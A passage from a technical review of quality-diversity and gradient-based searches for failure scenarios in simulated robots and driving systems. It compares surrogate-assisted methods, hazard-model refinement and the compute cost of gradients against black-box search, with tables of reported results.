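The next round starts with an empty surrogate archive but keeps the ground-truth archive, which is the final result. A wrong prediction can therefore waste a simulation, but it cannot add a false failure to the ground-truth archive.

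In the first rounds, the network predicts badly because it has been trained on little data. The selected scenarios still differ widely in their predicted measures, so they are usually more varied training data than a random sample. Nikolaidis adds that exact values matter little at this stage because better scenarios will replace the early ones.

Emptying the surrogate archive turned out to be important. Each retraining changes the network, so each new search tends to fill different cells of the ground-truth archive, and together the searches cover it densely. If the surrogate archive were not emptied, an old overestimate could also keep out a better scenario. Suppose an early network predicts 95 s for a scenario that really takes 40 s. That entry would keep its cell against a later scenario correctly predicted to take 80 s, which might then never reach the simulator.

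The surrogate of Bhatt and colleagues uses two networks. The first predicts a 32-by-32 grid showing where the robot and the person will spend their time. The second predicts f and m from this grid and θ. Nikolaidis reports that in earlier experiments with video games, predicting the agent's movements as well as the outcome was essential for good performance.

### Joysticks and packages

Bhatt and colleagues tested DSAS on two tasks with a robot arm. The first is the joystick task from the earlier experiment, with the same objective and nine parameters. The measures are the distance between the objects and how far the user's input strays from the best path.

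In the second task, a person sticks labels on three packages while the robot stamps them. They cannot work on the same package at once, so the robot estimates where the person is heading and moves to a different package. The scenario parameters are the six coordinates of the packages, and the objective is the time to finish, up to 100 s. In version I of the task, the behavior measures are the smallest distance between packages and the highest probability the robot assigns to a wrong guess. In version II, they are the length of the robot's path and the total time spent waiting.

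Each method could run 10,000 simulations. SAS is DSAS with CMA-MAE, the derivative-free counterpart of CMA-MAEGA, in the inner loop. The other methods use no surrogate. In the first of the two extra settings, a joystick robot takes over only once it is confident of the goal, with a limit of 20 s. The second is a package task that also varies the person's speed and rationality. The table gives QD-scores in thousands, comparable only within a row.

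| Setting | Parameters | DSAS | SAS | CMA-MAE | MAP-Elites | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick | 9 | 21.40 | 21.04 | 17.97 | 11.76 | 9.65 |
| Joystick, second robot policy | 9 | 41.25 | 40.73 | 33.80 | 24.15 | 19.85 |
| Packages, version I | 6 | 106.87 | 112.96 | 87.40 | 67.73 | 62.38 |
| Packages, version I, varied person | 8 | 106.57 | 120.79 | 120.69 | 81.01 | 65.51 |
| Packages, version II | 6 | 19.26 | 18.73 | 15.61 | 18.44 | 13.86 |

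### Cheap predictions or gradients?

An ablation separates the effect of using a surrogate from the effect of using its gradients. CMA-MAE uses no surrogate, SAS uses one without its gradients, and DSAS uses the gradients too. In the three main settings, the surrogate raised the QD-score by 17% to 29%, while adding gradients changed it by between −5% and +3%, so nearly all of the gain came from the surrogate's predictions. DSAS was significantly better than SAS on the joystick task, significantly worse on version I of the package task, and not significantly different on version II.

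Bhatt and colleagues conjecture that gradients helped on the joystick task because it has nine parameters instead of six. But DSAS scored 12% below SAS in the setting with eight parameters, which fits this explanation poorly. The outcome in that setting is hard to predict because small changes in the person's speed or rationality alter the whole interaction. CMA-MAE, which uses no surrogate, matched SAS and beat DSAS there. So the quality of the surrogate network may matter more than the number of parameters.

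Another, simpler reason to expect little from gradients here is that their main benefit is to reduce the number of candidates a search must evaluate, and the surrogate already makes each evaluation fast. With nine parameters, CMA-MAE has to learn a covariance matrix with only 45 distinct entries, which is easy when it can evaluate many candidates quickly. The case for surrogate gradients would be stronger with hundreds of parameters, which these experiments didn't include.

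Some of the learned gradients were unnecessary. The distance between two objects is a simple function of their coordinates, so a tester can differentiate it exactly. The same is true of the noise in the joystick input. Only the completion time and the measures that depend on the robot's behavior, such as its path length, need a network.

Even the surrogate doesn't always help. MAP-Elites did about as well as both surrogate methods on version II of the package task, because small random shifts of the packages easily change the length of the robot's path. The surrogate saved running time in the package task, where one simulation takes a couple of minutes, but not in the joystick task, where it takes seconds.

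### What the searches found

On the joystick task, both surrogate methods found failures in which the user's input was nearly perfect and the objects stood far apart. MAP-Elites found none in that part of the archive, so a developer who relied on it could have concluded that such scenes were safe.

The package task produced several kinds of failure. In one, the robot headed for the second package because it estimated that the person was more likely to be going elsewhere. The person was going to the same package, and by the time the robot's estimate changed, it had to travel all the way back to the first package. In another, the robot inferred the person's goal correctly, but its arm came close to its joint limits, so it had to stop and plan a new path. In a third, the robot and the person worked smoothly until only one package was left and both needed it.

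A wrong guess did not always cause a long delay. In one scenario the robot assigned a probability of 0.9 to the wrong package, but the team finished in a fairly average 77 s. The developer can use the wrong-guess probability as an archive axis to distinguish delays caused by bad inference from delays with other causes.

Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios on a real arm, with a user who copied the simulated person's movements. This shows that the failures can happen outside the simulator if somebody moves that way, but it doesn't measure how often people do. The search also exposed errors in the simulation. For example, small mistakes in the file that describes the robot kept the simulated arm from reaching some packages that the real one could reach.

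### Accurate values, wrong slopes

On version I of the package task, the DSAS surrogate's predictions were off by an average of 3.4 s for the completion time, 0.02 for the smallest distance and 0.09 for the wrong-guess probability. Cells are 0.01 wide along both measures, so a typical scenario lands about two cells off in distance and nine in probability. Across all the tasks, only 2% to 4% of scenarios fell in the predicted cell. The method still worked because the scenarios stayed spread out, and the outer loop sorted them by their simulated values.

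These figures cover only the network's predicted values. A gradient search also depends on the network's slopes, which Bhatt and colleagues did not measure, and a network can predict values accurately but have useless slopes. For example, if its error is 0.01 sin(500x), the error never exceeds 0.01, but the error's derivative, 5 cos(500x), can be as large as 5.

In the braking example, let x be the initial gap in meters. The true failure score falls by 1 m for each extra meter of gap. With this error, the predicted score is never more than 1 cm off, but its slope varies between −6 and +4. At about 44% of initial gaps the slope has the wrong sign, so a small step uphill on the predicted score would make the scenario safer.

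The error from the ripple changes by at most 0.02 m between any two gaps, so over a step of 1 m it distorts the average slope by at most 0.02. It would therefore hardly affect a derivative-free search, which compares only values at separate points. A tester can also get a better gradient from the same network by averaging its gradients over nearby scenarios. If the gaps vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the average of 100 gradients typically has an error of about 0.35, compared with up to 5 for a single gradient.

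The example shows only that a low prediction error does not guarantee a good gradient, and real networks may not have such a regular ripple. Training on values, as DSAS does, penalizes a wrong slope only when it makes the prediction wrong at some training scenario. Training scenarios are sparse, since even 10,000 of them spread evenly in a grid over nine parameters would cover fewer than three values per parameter.

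Sparse data can also make a surrogate's gradient more useful than the simulator's. For the car that brakes when the gap falls to 26 m, the simulator's exact derivative has the wrong sign, because the final gap follows a sawtooth with teeth 8 cm wide. A network trained on scenarios with gaps tens of centimeters apart has too few samples to show the teeth, so it will probably learn the overall trend, which is what a search with long steps needs. A surrogate can also help when it is trained on crash flags, because its output usually changes gradually between crashes and safe runs, where the flag itself has zero slope.

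The tester has to check whether the surrogate's gradients are accurate. When CMA-MEGA runs on a simulator, it simulates every branch, so the gradient is tested without extra simulations. In DSAS most branches never reach the simulator, so the tester has to set aside some simulations for pairs of nearby scenarios and compare the change the surrogate predicts with the change in the simulator.

Seyam and colleagues made only part of this check for their simplified driving planners, which contain copies of the real planners' decision-making layers. They confirmed that the copied layers reproduced the real planner's path when given its internal features, and that the gradients were finite and of similar size across scenes. Neither test shows whether the real planner would respond to a moved car as the gradient predicts.

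Their transfer experiment is indirect evidence that the gradients carried information specific to each planner. Training DiffusionDrive on scenes generated against its own surrogate reduced its collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, while training it on scenes generated against SparseDrive reduced the rate by only 6.7. If the gradients had carried no such information, the two sets of scenes should have helped about equally.

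### How a search ends up at the surrogate's errors

An archive of predictions overstates scores even if the network's errors average zero. Suppose 100 candidates land in one cell, each really takes 50 s, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 4 s. The archive keeps the highest prediction, which will be about 60 s. With 10,000 candidates, it will be about 65 s. A longer search therefore selects scenarios with larger errors without finding worse failures.

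The gradient of a surrogate's prediction is the sum of the true gradient and the gradient of the error, so a step along it tends to raise both the true objective and the error. If many scenarios reach the time limit, the true objective is flat and the gradient comes entirely from the error. CMA-MEGA normalizes gradients, so even a tiny error then produces a full-length step.

Bhatt and colleagues saw an extreme case on version I of the package task. Their repair step moves a package that lies outside the workspace back to the nearest valid position, so placing it even farther out usually changes nothing in the simulated scenario, but the network can predict ever higher scores for such positions. DSAS and SAS normally subtract from the predicted objective the distance that the repair moves the packages. Without this penalty, the searches moved toward huge coordinates with high predicted scores,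 and numerical errors kept every run from finishing. SAS failed in the same way although it uses no gradients, so optimizing predictions is risky even without them.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the same effect in *world models*, networks that predict what an agent's actions will lead to. A planner, which also used no gradients, searched for actions that the model predicted would bring the agent to a goal, and the researchers ran its plan in a simulator after every iteration. On a task called Wall, in which the agent has to pass through a door, the share of successful plans rose to 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling.

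The model's predicted cost was also little better than chance at separating failed plans from successful ones. Restricting the actions to the range of the training data helped on Wall, but it did not help on a task with a robot arm and a cube, because nearly all the actions there were already within that range. The penalty used by Bhatt and colleagues has the same limitation, since it keeps the packages inside the workspace but does nothing about errors the network makes there.

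Tian and colleagues used a second network to infer the actions from the predicted states. The planner then penalized plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones, which raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%. DSAS predicts outcomes instead of a sequence of states, so this check doesn't apply directly. A tester can still compare predicted with simulated scores for inner loops of different lengths, and shorten the loop if the gap grows.

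### What retraining corrects

Suppose the network predicts a final gap of −3 m in the braking example, but the simulation gives +2 m. The tester has used a simulation on a false failure, but the scenario joins the training data with its simulated gap. The retrained network should predict a larger gap there, so the next search is less likely to return. Over many rounds, this removes false failures in the regions the search visits.

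The opposite error is harder to correct. If the network predicts a gap of 5 m for a scenario that ends in a collision, any scenario with a smaller predicted gap can take its cell in the surrogate archive. The simulator then never runs the colliding scenario, so the network gets no data that would correct the error.

This problem affects a quality-diversity search less than ordinary optimization, because the surrogate archive also keeps scenarios in cells where the network predicts only mild outcomes. Simulating some of these scenarios can reveal failures that the network missed. The problem remains within each cell, so a tester could reserve part of the simulation budget for random scenarios, or for scenarios where the network is likely to be wrong.

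*Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for valid starting states and action sequences that reliably make a world model's predictions fail, using a limited number of trials. Its specialized method appeared most useful when the inputs were of different kinds and interacted, while standard search remained competitive in simpler spaces.

The largest errors are not always the most useful ones to correct. *PROWL* (2026) trains an adversary to find actions whose results a world model predicts badly, then uses them as training data. With only a weak constraint to stay close to ordinary behavior, the adversary learned to swing the camera about roughly twice as fast as the better-constrained versions did. The model could learn to predict this motion, but this used capacity without improving its dynamics. In scenario testing, simulating wildly implausible traffic would likewise correct errors that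 hardly matter. Both methods look for mistakes in the world model itself, so their results don't show how well a search would find failures of a tested agent.

### A learned hazard model in CARLA

A surrogate can also supply gradients to a search without an archive. *From Particles to Perils* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced PtoP, which chooses where vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians start around the car being tested in CARLA. A separate method, such as a version of KING, then controls how they move.

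PtoP first generates random starting layouts and picks the one farthest from all the layouts it has already run. It then refines this layout with a *hazard model*, a small network that predicts a risk between 0 and 1 from one road user's starting position, heading and lane overlap relative to the tested car. The training target is based on the distance, heading and closing speed around the moment the two were closest, so the network can learn from near misses as well as collisions. PtoP retrains the network after every run.

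The refinement uses Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which moves a group of points, called particles, toward high values while keeping them apart. Each particle x is the starting position and heading of one road user. Its movement in one step is proportional to

φ(xᵢ) = (1/N) Σⱼ [k(xⱼ, xᵢ) τ∇h(xⱼ) + β∇k(xⱼ, xᵢ)],

where N is the number of particles and h is the predicted hazard. The last gradient is with respect to xⱼ. The kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/b) is 1 for identical particles and fades with distance. The first term pulls particles toward higher risk, and nearby particles share their gradients. The second pushes them apart. τ and β set the strength of the two terms.

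For example, suppose two road users are 10 m and 12 m ahead of the tested car, with b = 4 and τ = β = 1, and the predicted risk rises by 0.1 for each meter closer. The attraction moves both about 0.07 m toward the car, while the repulsion moves each 0.18 m away from the other. After one step of unit size, they are at 9.75 m and 12.12 m. Liang and colleagues found that with τ = 5, the attraction outweighed the repulsion and the road users piled up unrealistically in one place.

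This repulsion spreads the starting positions of road users within a single scenario, whereas SQUAD's repulsion spreads scenarios over behavior measures. The difference matters because different starting conditions can lead to the same behavior. For example, the two braking scenarios with gaps of 30 m and 33 m share one cell of the archive, but a method that rewards distance between parameters treats them as different.

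### How large were PtoP's gains?

Liang and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 27.68% in the rate of safety violations, 9.6% in diversity and 16.78% in map coverage. The violation rate was 5 percentage points higher, at 23.06% compared with 18.06%. Diversity, measured as the average distance between starting layouts, was 0.331 compared with 0.302. Map coverage, the share of the map's possible starting positions that appear near the tested car in violations, was 63.54% compared with 54.41%. The paper's results also include larger gains than these in diversity and map coverage. On the rural map Town7, for example, PtoP covered 79.65% and one baseline 55.70%, a relative gain of 43%.

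The table shows violation rates for Apollo, a widely used driving system, averaged over four repetitions of 400 runs. Violations include collisions, crossing a solid line, running a red light and standing still for too long. MOSAT and GARL choose starting layouts with a genetic algorithm, while the KING baseline starts from random layouts. The last column shows PtoP with random layouts, which SVGD then refines.

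| Map | PtoP | KING | MOSAT | GARL | PtoP, random layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town1 | 23.06% | 21.00% | 19.38% | 18.06% | 20.21% |
| Town4 | 18.31% | 15.19% | 15.69% | 15.00% | 15.06% |
| Town7 | 30.13% | 26.13% | 24.00% | 24.63% | 27.19% |
| Town10 | 19.81% | 17.13% | 17.38% | 17.89% | 16.25% |

The gain in violation rate over KING was not statistically significant on Town1 or Town7. The reported test result for Town1 has the opposite sign from the difference in averages, so one of them must be wrong.

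The last column raises doubts about how much SVGD contributed. Averaged over the four maps, random layouts led to violations in 19.9% of runs with KING alone and in 19.7% when SVGD refined the layouts first. Full PtoP reached 22.8%. If the first two versions controlled the traffic in the same way, the hazard model's gradients did not raise the violation rate by themselves, and the gain appeared only when PtoP also picked layouts far from earlier ones. The study did not test that selection rule without SVGD, so the rule may account for most of the gain.

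The same comparison helps explain the gain in diversity. With random layouts, the average distance between starting layouts on Town1 fell from 0.331 to 0.301, about the same as KING's 0.302. But SVGD did seem to increase map coverage, which was higher than KING's on three of the four maps even with random layouts.

Trajectory coverage, the share of the map's waypoints that the other road users pass, is the study's only diversity metric for what happens after the start. KING scored slightly higher than PtoP on this metric on all four maps. PtoP's added variety is therefore in the starting conditions, and the study gives little reason to expect that it finds more kinds of failure.

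### Gradients through a world model

A DSAS surrogate predicts a scenario's outcome directly. A world model predicts one step at a time, and the tested agent chooses its next action from each predicted state. The tester can therefore reuse the world model for different agents and compute new measures from the predicted states without retraining it. But a gradient of the outcome has to pass through every step, as in a conventional simulator, so errors can grow from step to step. The agent must also be differentiable, unless the tester leaves its reaction out of the gradient, as KING does.

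Researchers have used such gradients mainly to train agents or plan their behavior. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that if a model is inaccurate in the states an agent visits, its gradients can lead to behavior that works only inside the model. A failure search could likewise find crashes that happen only inside the model.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) improves a world model's gradients by training it on states and actions perturbed in the direction that increases its prediction error fastest. This smoothed the planning objective and made gradient-based planning more stable. The method improves the gradients more directly than retraining on sampled scenarios does, but it was designed for planning successful actions, and nobody seems to have tried it for finding failures.

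No published method appears to combine gradients through a world model's dynamics with gradients of behavior measures. *StressDream* comes closest, but it skips the gradient through its video model's denoising steps and has no archive.

Current world models may also be least reliable where a failure search needs them most. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared seven world models with conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot. In simulation, they chose pairs of similar scenes where a small difference, such as a slightly moved basket, lowers a robot's success rate. On RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the drop.

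This evidence is about differences between nearby scenes, which is closer to what a gradient describes than a model's average accuracy is. If a model understates every parameter's effect by the same factor, the normalized gradient doesn't change, because its direction stays the same. But if the model captures the effect of the basket's size and misses the effect of its position, the gradient points more toward changing the size, and the search may never move the basket to where the robot fails.

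## When are gradients worth their cost?

Computing even an accurate gradient takes time that a tester could use to simulate more scenarios. To compare the two uses, the tester can measure time in simulator runs. Let G be the time needed to compute one gradient, in this unit, not counting the run it differentiates.

One iteration of CMA-MEGA takes λ + 1 simulations and one set of k + 1 gradients, where λ is the number of branches and k the number of measures. It therefore costs

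λ + 1 + (k + 1)G.

The 2021 experiments used λ = 36 and two measures. If each of the three gradients takes as much compute as four runs, an iteration of CMA-MEGA takes the equivalent of 37 + 12 = 49 runs. OMG-MEGA needs new gradients for every candidate, so one candidate takes the equivalent of 1 + 12 = 13 runs, and 37 candidates take 481. A black-box search such as CMA-ME evaluates 37 candidates in 37 runs.

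### How many runs does a gradient cost?

If a program computes a function in T elementary operations, reverse-mode differentiation can compute the function and its whole gradient in at most C × T operations. The constant C depends only on the kinds of elementary operation in the program, not on the number of parameters. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, states this theorem, and *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces this "cheap gradient principle" to an observation by Phil Wolfe.

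For p outputs, *Randomized Forward Mode of Automatic Differentiation For Optimization Algorithms* (2023) puts the total, including the run itself, at between 1 + 2p and 1.5 + 2.5p evaluations of the function. That is 3 to 4 runs for one output and 7 to 9 for three. Because the three gradients share one forward run, an iteration of CMA-MEGA with two measures would take 43 to 45 runs, which makes the figure of 49 slightly pessimistic.

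These bounds count operations, and the slowdown in running time can be larger. *Computing eigenfrequency sensitivities near exceptional points* (2024) warns that applying automatic differentiation to large simulation codes as a black box usually exceeds the theoretical factor, for example because of memory use. In the failure-search tasks that Dawson and colleagues timed, computing gradients added 0.1 to 3.7 times the running time of the simulation alone.

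The compute needed for a gradient also depends on the implementation. In *Differentiate the Solver, Not the Equation*, Shu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) derived a backward pass by hand for a soft-body simulator. On the same GPU, it was 33 times faster than automatic differentiation through the same solver and used 71 times less memory. If a poor implementation raised G to 20, an iteration of CMA-MEGA would take the equivalent of 97 runs, and a single OMG-MEGA candidate would take 61.

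### Memory over long runs

Reverse mode needs more memory for longer runs. *Symplectic Neural Networks for Learning Non-Separable Hamiltonians* (2026) measured linear growth from 4 to 32 steps on a small physics problem. Scenario tests can be far longer. If a simulator produces 50 MB of intermediate values per step, a run of 1,000 steps needs 50 GB, which is more than many graphics cards hold.

*Checkpointing* reduces memory use by saving the state at only some of the steps and recomputing the rest. In the example, the program could save the state every 32 steps. During the backward pass, it would then rerun one stretch of 32 steps at a time and keep the intermediate values for that stretch only. Memory use falls to about 1.6 GB plus the saved states, but the program has to do roughly one more run. *DLO-Lab* (2026), a simulator for handling flexible objects such as ropes, uses checkpointing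 because its tasks often take thousands of steps.

Saving fewer states takes more time. Shu and colleagues note in their survey of differentiable simulation that saving about √T states for T steps requires a constant number of extra forward runs, while saving about log T states requires a number that grows with log T. If the program saves only the starting state, it must recompute each later state from the start, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that the time then grows with the square of the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, the program would simulate about 500,000 steps, or 500 full runs.

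According to *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), checkpointing generally works best when a computation has many steps and each needs little memory. A driving simulator that moves simple vehicle models fits that description better than one that renders camera images at every step. The rerun steps must also reproduce the original ones exactly. Some graphics processors add numbers in an unpredictable order. According to the survey by Shu and colleagues, the rerun steps can then differ slightly from the originals, which may change the gradient in sensitive simulations.

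CMA-MEGA needs this memory for one scenario per iteration, but not for simulating its branches. OMG-MEGA and SQUAD need it for every scenario they move, so fewer of their simulations fit on one card at once.

### Finite differences are cheap for small scenarios

If a simulator provides no derivatives, finite differences can estimate them with one extra run for each of the n scenario parameters, or two if the tester perturbs each parameter in both directions. Every run returns the objective and all k measures, so the same n runs yield all k + 1 gradients. The table compares the compute needed for one CMA-MEGA iteration using finite differences with n extra runs and using automatic differentiation at four runs per gradient.

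| Scenario | Parameters | Finite differences | Automatic differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two braking cars | 3 | 40 | 49 |
| Joystick task | 9 | 46 | 49 |
| Overtaking on a highway | 20 | 57 | 49 |
| KING with four other vehicles | 640 | 677 | 49 |
| Linear projection benchmark | 1,000 | 1,037 | 49 |
| Color texture of 64 by 64 pixels | 12,288 | 12,325 | 49 |

The two methods require the same amount of computation at 12 parameters. At 20, automatic differentiation saves only eight runs per iteration, which would hardly justify rewriting a simulator. For full trajectories or textures, gradient search may be possible only with automatic differentiation.

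The survey by Shu and colleagues includes a case with only three parameters. PhysAvatar, a system that reconstructs clothed people from video, fits a garment's density, stretching stiffness and bending stiffness by running a cloth simulator. The simulator had no analytic gradient available, so PhysAvatar's developers used finite differences.

Finite differences also have an advantage when there are many measures, because their compute depends on the number of parameters, n, while that of reverse mode depends on the number of measures, k. With 20 parameters and 16 measures, finite differences take 20 extra runs and reverse mode takes the equivalent of 17 × 4 = 68. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* estimates that DQD would need up to 196,608 measure gradients per iteration on its tasks and calls this computationally intractable. Forward-mode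 differentiation also takes compute proportional to n. It avoids the approximation error of finite differences and needs no record of earlier steps, but the simulator has to support it.

Each finite-difference run simulates a valid scenario, as long as the perturbed parameters stay within their limits, so the search can also consider that scenario for the archive. These scenarios are close to the current one, so few will fill an empty cell, but some may be slightly more severe failures than the ones already stored.

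### The break-even point

Gradients repay their cost if they improve the archive enough to make up for the runs they replace. A CMA-MEGA iteration produces λ + 1 candidates, so each candidate costs

r = 1 + (k + 1)G/(λ + 1)

runs, while a candidate from a black-box search costs one. On average, a CMA-MEGA candidate must therefore improve the archive more than r times as much as a black-box candidate. For finite differences, n replaces (k + 1)G. The table shows r for two measures and 36 branches, with four runs per automatic gradient. It also shows how many candidates each search could try with a budget of 10,000 runs.

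| Search | Break-even factor r | Candidates from 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 1 | 10,000 |
| CMA-MEGA, automatic differentiation | 1.32 | 7,550 |
| CMA-MEGA, finite differences, 20 parameters | 1.54 | 6,490 |
| OMG-MEGA, automatic differentiation | 13 | 770 |
| CMA-MEGA, finite differences, 1,000 parameters | 28 | 360 |

More branches per gradient lower r. With 100 branches, automatic differentiation would lower it to 1.12, but the current scenario would then move less often for the same budget. Fewer branches raise r, which limits the savings from a smaller batch. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* cut the batch size from 32 to 16 in its face-generation experiments to save computation. If each gradient takes as much computation as four runs, this would raise r from 1.36 to 1.71 and reduce the computation per iteration by only about a third.

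An empty archive is easier to improve than a full one, so the improvement from one candidate changes during a search. Comparing how many evaluations each method needs to reach the same QD-score is fairer. The longest experiments by Fontaine and Nikolaidis allow this comparison on the sphere with 1,000 parameters, where the derivative-free algorithms still trailed CMA-MEGA after 36 million evaluations. CMA-MEGA would have stayed within that total even if each gradient had required almost 1,200 evaluations. Estimating the gradients by finite differences would have brought its total to about 10 million, so even that would have been worthwhile on this benchmark.

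The gains from gradients were smaller on the other benchmarks. On the arm with 100 parameters, CMA-ME matched CMA-MEGA after the same number of iterations, so gradients gave no benefit to justify their extra compute. On StyleGAN, the Adam variant of CMA-MEGA scored 15% higher than CMA-ME. If each gradient takes as much compute as four runs, CMA-ME could have run for about 3,600 more iterations with the same compute, and we can't tell from the final scores alone whether it would have caught up.

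Whether gradients are worth computing depends partly on the number of parameters, n. As a rough estimate, suppose a gradient step improves the archive √n times as much as a random step, since it moves a smooth measure roughly √n times as far. Finite differences with 36 branches would then be worth the extra computation as long as √n exceeded 1 + n/37, which holds up to about 1,300 parameters. Automatic differentiation at r = 1.32 would be worth it with as few as two parameters.

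That estimate overstates the value of gradients in small problems. With 20 parameters, CMA-ME has only 210 distinct covariance entries to learn, compared with about 205,000 for KING's 640. In the surrogate experiments with six to nine parameters, gradients changed the QD-score by −5% to +3%. Those gradients came from a network and required no simulator runs, but gains that small would probably not justify even r = 1.24, the factor for finite differences with nine parameters.

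### Elapsed time on many machines

Counting runs measures total computation, but a tester with many machines may care more about elapsed time. With 37 machines, a black-box search simulates its whole batch in the time of one run. CMA-MEGA has to compute its gradients before it can make any branches. If each gradient takes as long as four runs and the gradients are computed one after another, an iteration takes 1 + 12 + 1 = 14 run-times, though its total computation is only 32% higher than the black-box search's.

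Finite differences can run in parallel. With 20 parameters, the current scenario and its 20 perturbed copies run at the same time, and then the 36 branches run at the same time, so an iteration takes as long as two runs. On a large cluster, finite differences can therefore be faster than automatic differentiation even when they use more computation in total.

### Estimating gradients from random samples

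Finite differences would take too many runs for a neural network with 20,000 weights, so researchers who wanted to apply CMA-MEGA to simulated walking robots had to estimate the gradients from far fewer. In 2022, *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* tested two ways of doing this. The solutions were controllers for four robots, Ant, Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker. The objective mainly rewarded forward speed, and the measures were the share of time each foot touched the ground.

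The first variant, CMA-MEGA (ES), makes 100 copies of the current controller, adds random noise to each, in 50 pairs with opposite noise, and simulates them. It estimates the objective's gradient by averaging the noise vectors, giving more weight to those whose copies ranked higher on the objective. It estimates each measure's gradient the same way, by ranking the same 100 runs on that measure, so adding measures doesn't require more runs. The second variant, CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES), also estimates the measure gradients this way but takes the objective's gradient from a critic, as PGA-MAP-Elites does.

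Both variants used 200 runs per iteration, 100 of them to estimate gradients, so the break-even factor was 2. Finite differences would have needed about 20,000 runs per iteration, but would have given a much more accurate gradient than the samples did. Fifty independent directions cover little of a space with 20,000 dimensions. Even on a linear function without noise, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient would be only about 0.05, compared with typically 0.007 for a random direction.

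Each algorithm had five trials of one million runs per robot. The table gives mean QD-scores in millions.

| Algorithm | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGA-MAP-Elites | 1.67 | 4.76 | 2.07 | 1.48 |
| CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) | 1.48 | 4.61 | 1.86 | 1.44 |
| CMA-MEGA (ES) | 1.65 | 4.49 | 1.02 | 0.37 |
| MAP-Elites | 1.42 | 4.18 | 1.84 | 0.45 |

PGA-MAP-Elites had the highest average on every robot. With only five trials, its lead over CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) was not statistically significant on any of them, but the researchers thought that more trials would probably reveal a significant lead on two. CMA-MEGA (ES) did significantly worse than PGA-MAP-Elites on Hopper and Walker. CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) also needed more runs than PGA-MAP-Elites on some tasks. On Hopper, for example, it took 400,000 runs to reach a score of 1.5 million, while PGA-MAP-Elites took 100,000.

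The researchers attribute the result to what made the tasks difficult. A robot that stands still and lifts its feet can produce almost any measure values, so the archive was easy to fill, and all four algorithms in the table filled at least 96% of it on every robot. The remaining work was to make the robots move faster. PGA-MAP-Elites took 5 million gradient steps on that objective in each trial, while the CMA-MEGA variants computed only 5,000 objective gradients, one per iteration, and used half of their runs for estimates that mainly served exploration.

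The critic's gradient needed no extra simulator runs, but training the critic required a graphics processor. CMA-MEGA (TD3, ES) took 13 to 23 hours per trial, compared with 3.5 to 7.4 hours for CMA-MEGA (ES). A tester who counts only simulator runs would miss the training time, so G should include it for any model that supplies gradients.

The scenarios in a failure search usually have far fewer parameters than these controllers. With 20 parameters, finite differences give the whole gradient in fewer runs than the 100 samples used here. The poor estimates from 2022 are therefore most relevant to large scenarios in simulators without derivatives, when it isn't practical to do an extra run for every parameter or to rewrite the simulator.

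### Work since 2022

Later methods changed where the gradients come from. In 2023, *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* extended the branching idea further into reinforcement learning. That year, Bhatt and colleagues took the gradients for scenario search from a surrogate model, which shifted computation from running the simulator to training.

CMA-MEGA and CMA-MAEGA remain standard baselines when exact gradients are available, and Lin and colleagues used both in February 2026. Black-box methods also remain in use, and *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes MAP-Elites as the canonical QD algorithm.

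SQUAD computes a single gradient per scenario, so if a gradient takes as much compute as four runs, each candidate takes as much as five, whatever the number of measures. With 36 branches, CMA-MEGA takes less compute per candidate up to 35 measures, and SQUAD takes less above 36.

### Choosing between DQD and black-box search

The table gives the conditions that favor each approach and the quantity that decides each one.

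| Quantity | Favors DQD | Favors black-box QD |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters, n | Hundreds or more, as in full trajectories or textures | A handful, so that random changes already reach most cells |
| Cost of a gradient, G | A few runs or less | Dozens of runs, because of memory limits or a poor implementation |
| Number of measures, k | Two or three | Dozens, each needing its own backward pass |
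| Branches per gradient, λ | Dozens, which spread the cost of each set of gradients | Only a few, because the budget is small |
| Improvement per candidate compared with black-box search | More than r, usually because some cells are hard to reach | Less than r, because the archive fills easily or the gradients are unreliable |
| Machines available | Fewer than the number of branches | Enough to run a whole batch at once |

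The improvement per candidate is the only one of these quantities that a tester can't know before searching, but a short trial can estimate it. The tester first times a run with and without gradients, then gives CMA-MEGA and CMA-ME equal computing time, for example 5% of the budget each, and compares their QD-scores. The tester needs to repeat the trial several times because both searches are random. An early lead may shrink once the easy cells are full, so the tester should also check whether the gap is still growing when the trial ends.

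For the nine-parameter joystick task, CMA-ME or MAP-Elites is the sensible starting point, and finite differences can be added with little extra compute if some cells stay empty. For the 640-parameter traffic task, finite differences would raise r to about 18, so the case for DQD depends on having a simulator or surrogate that can supply each gradient for the compute of a few runs.
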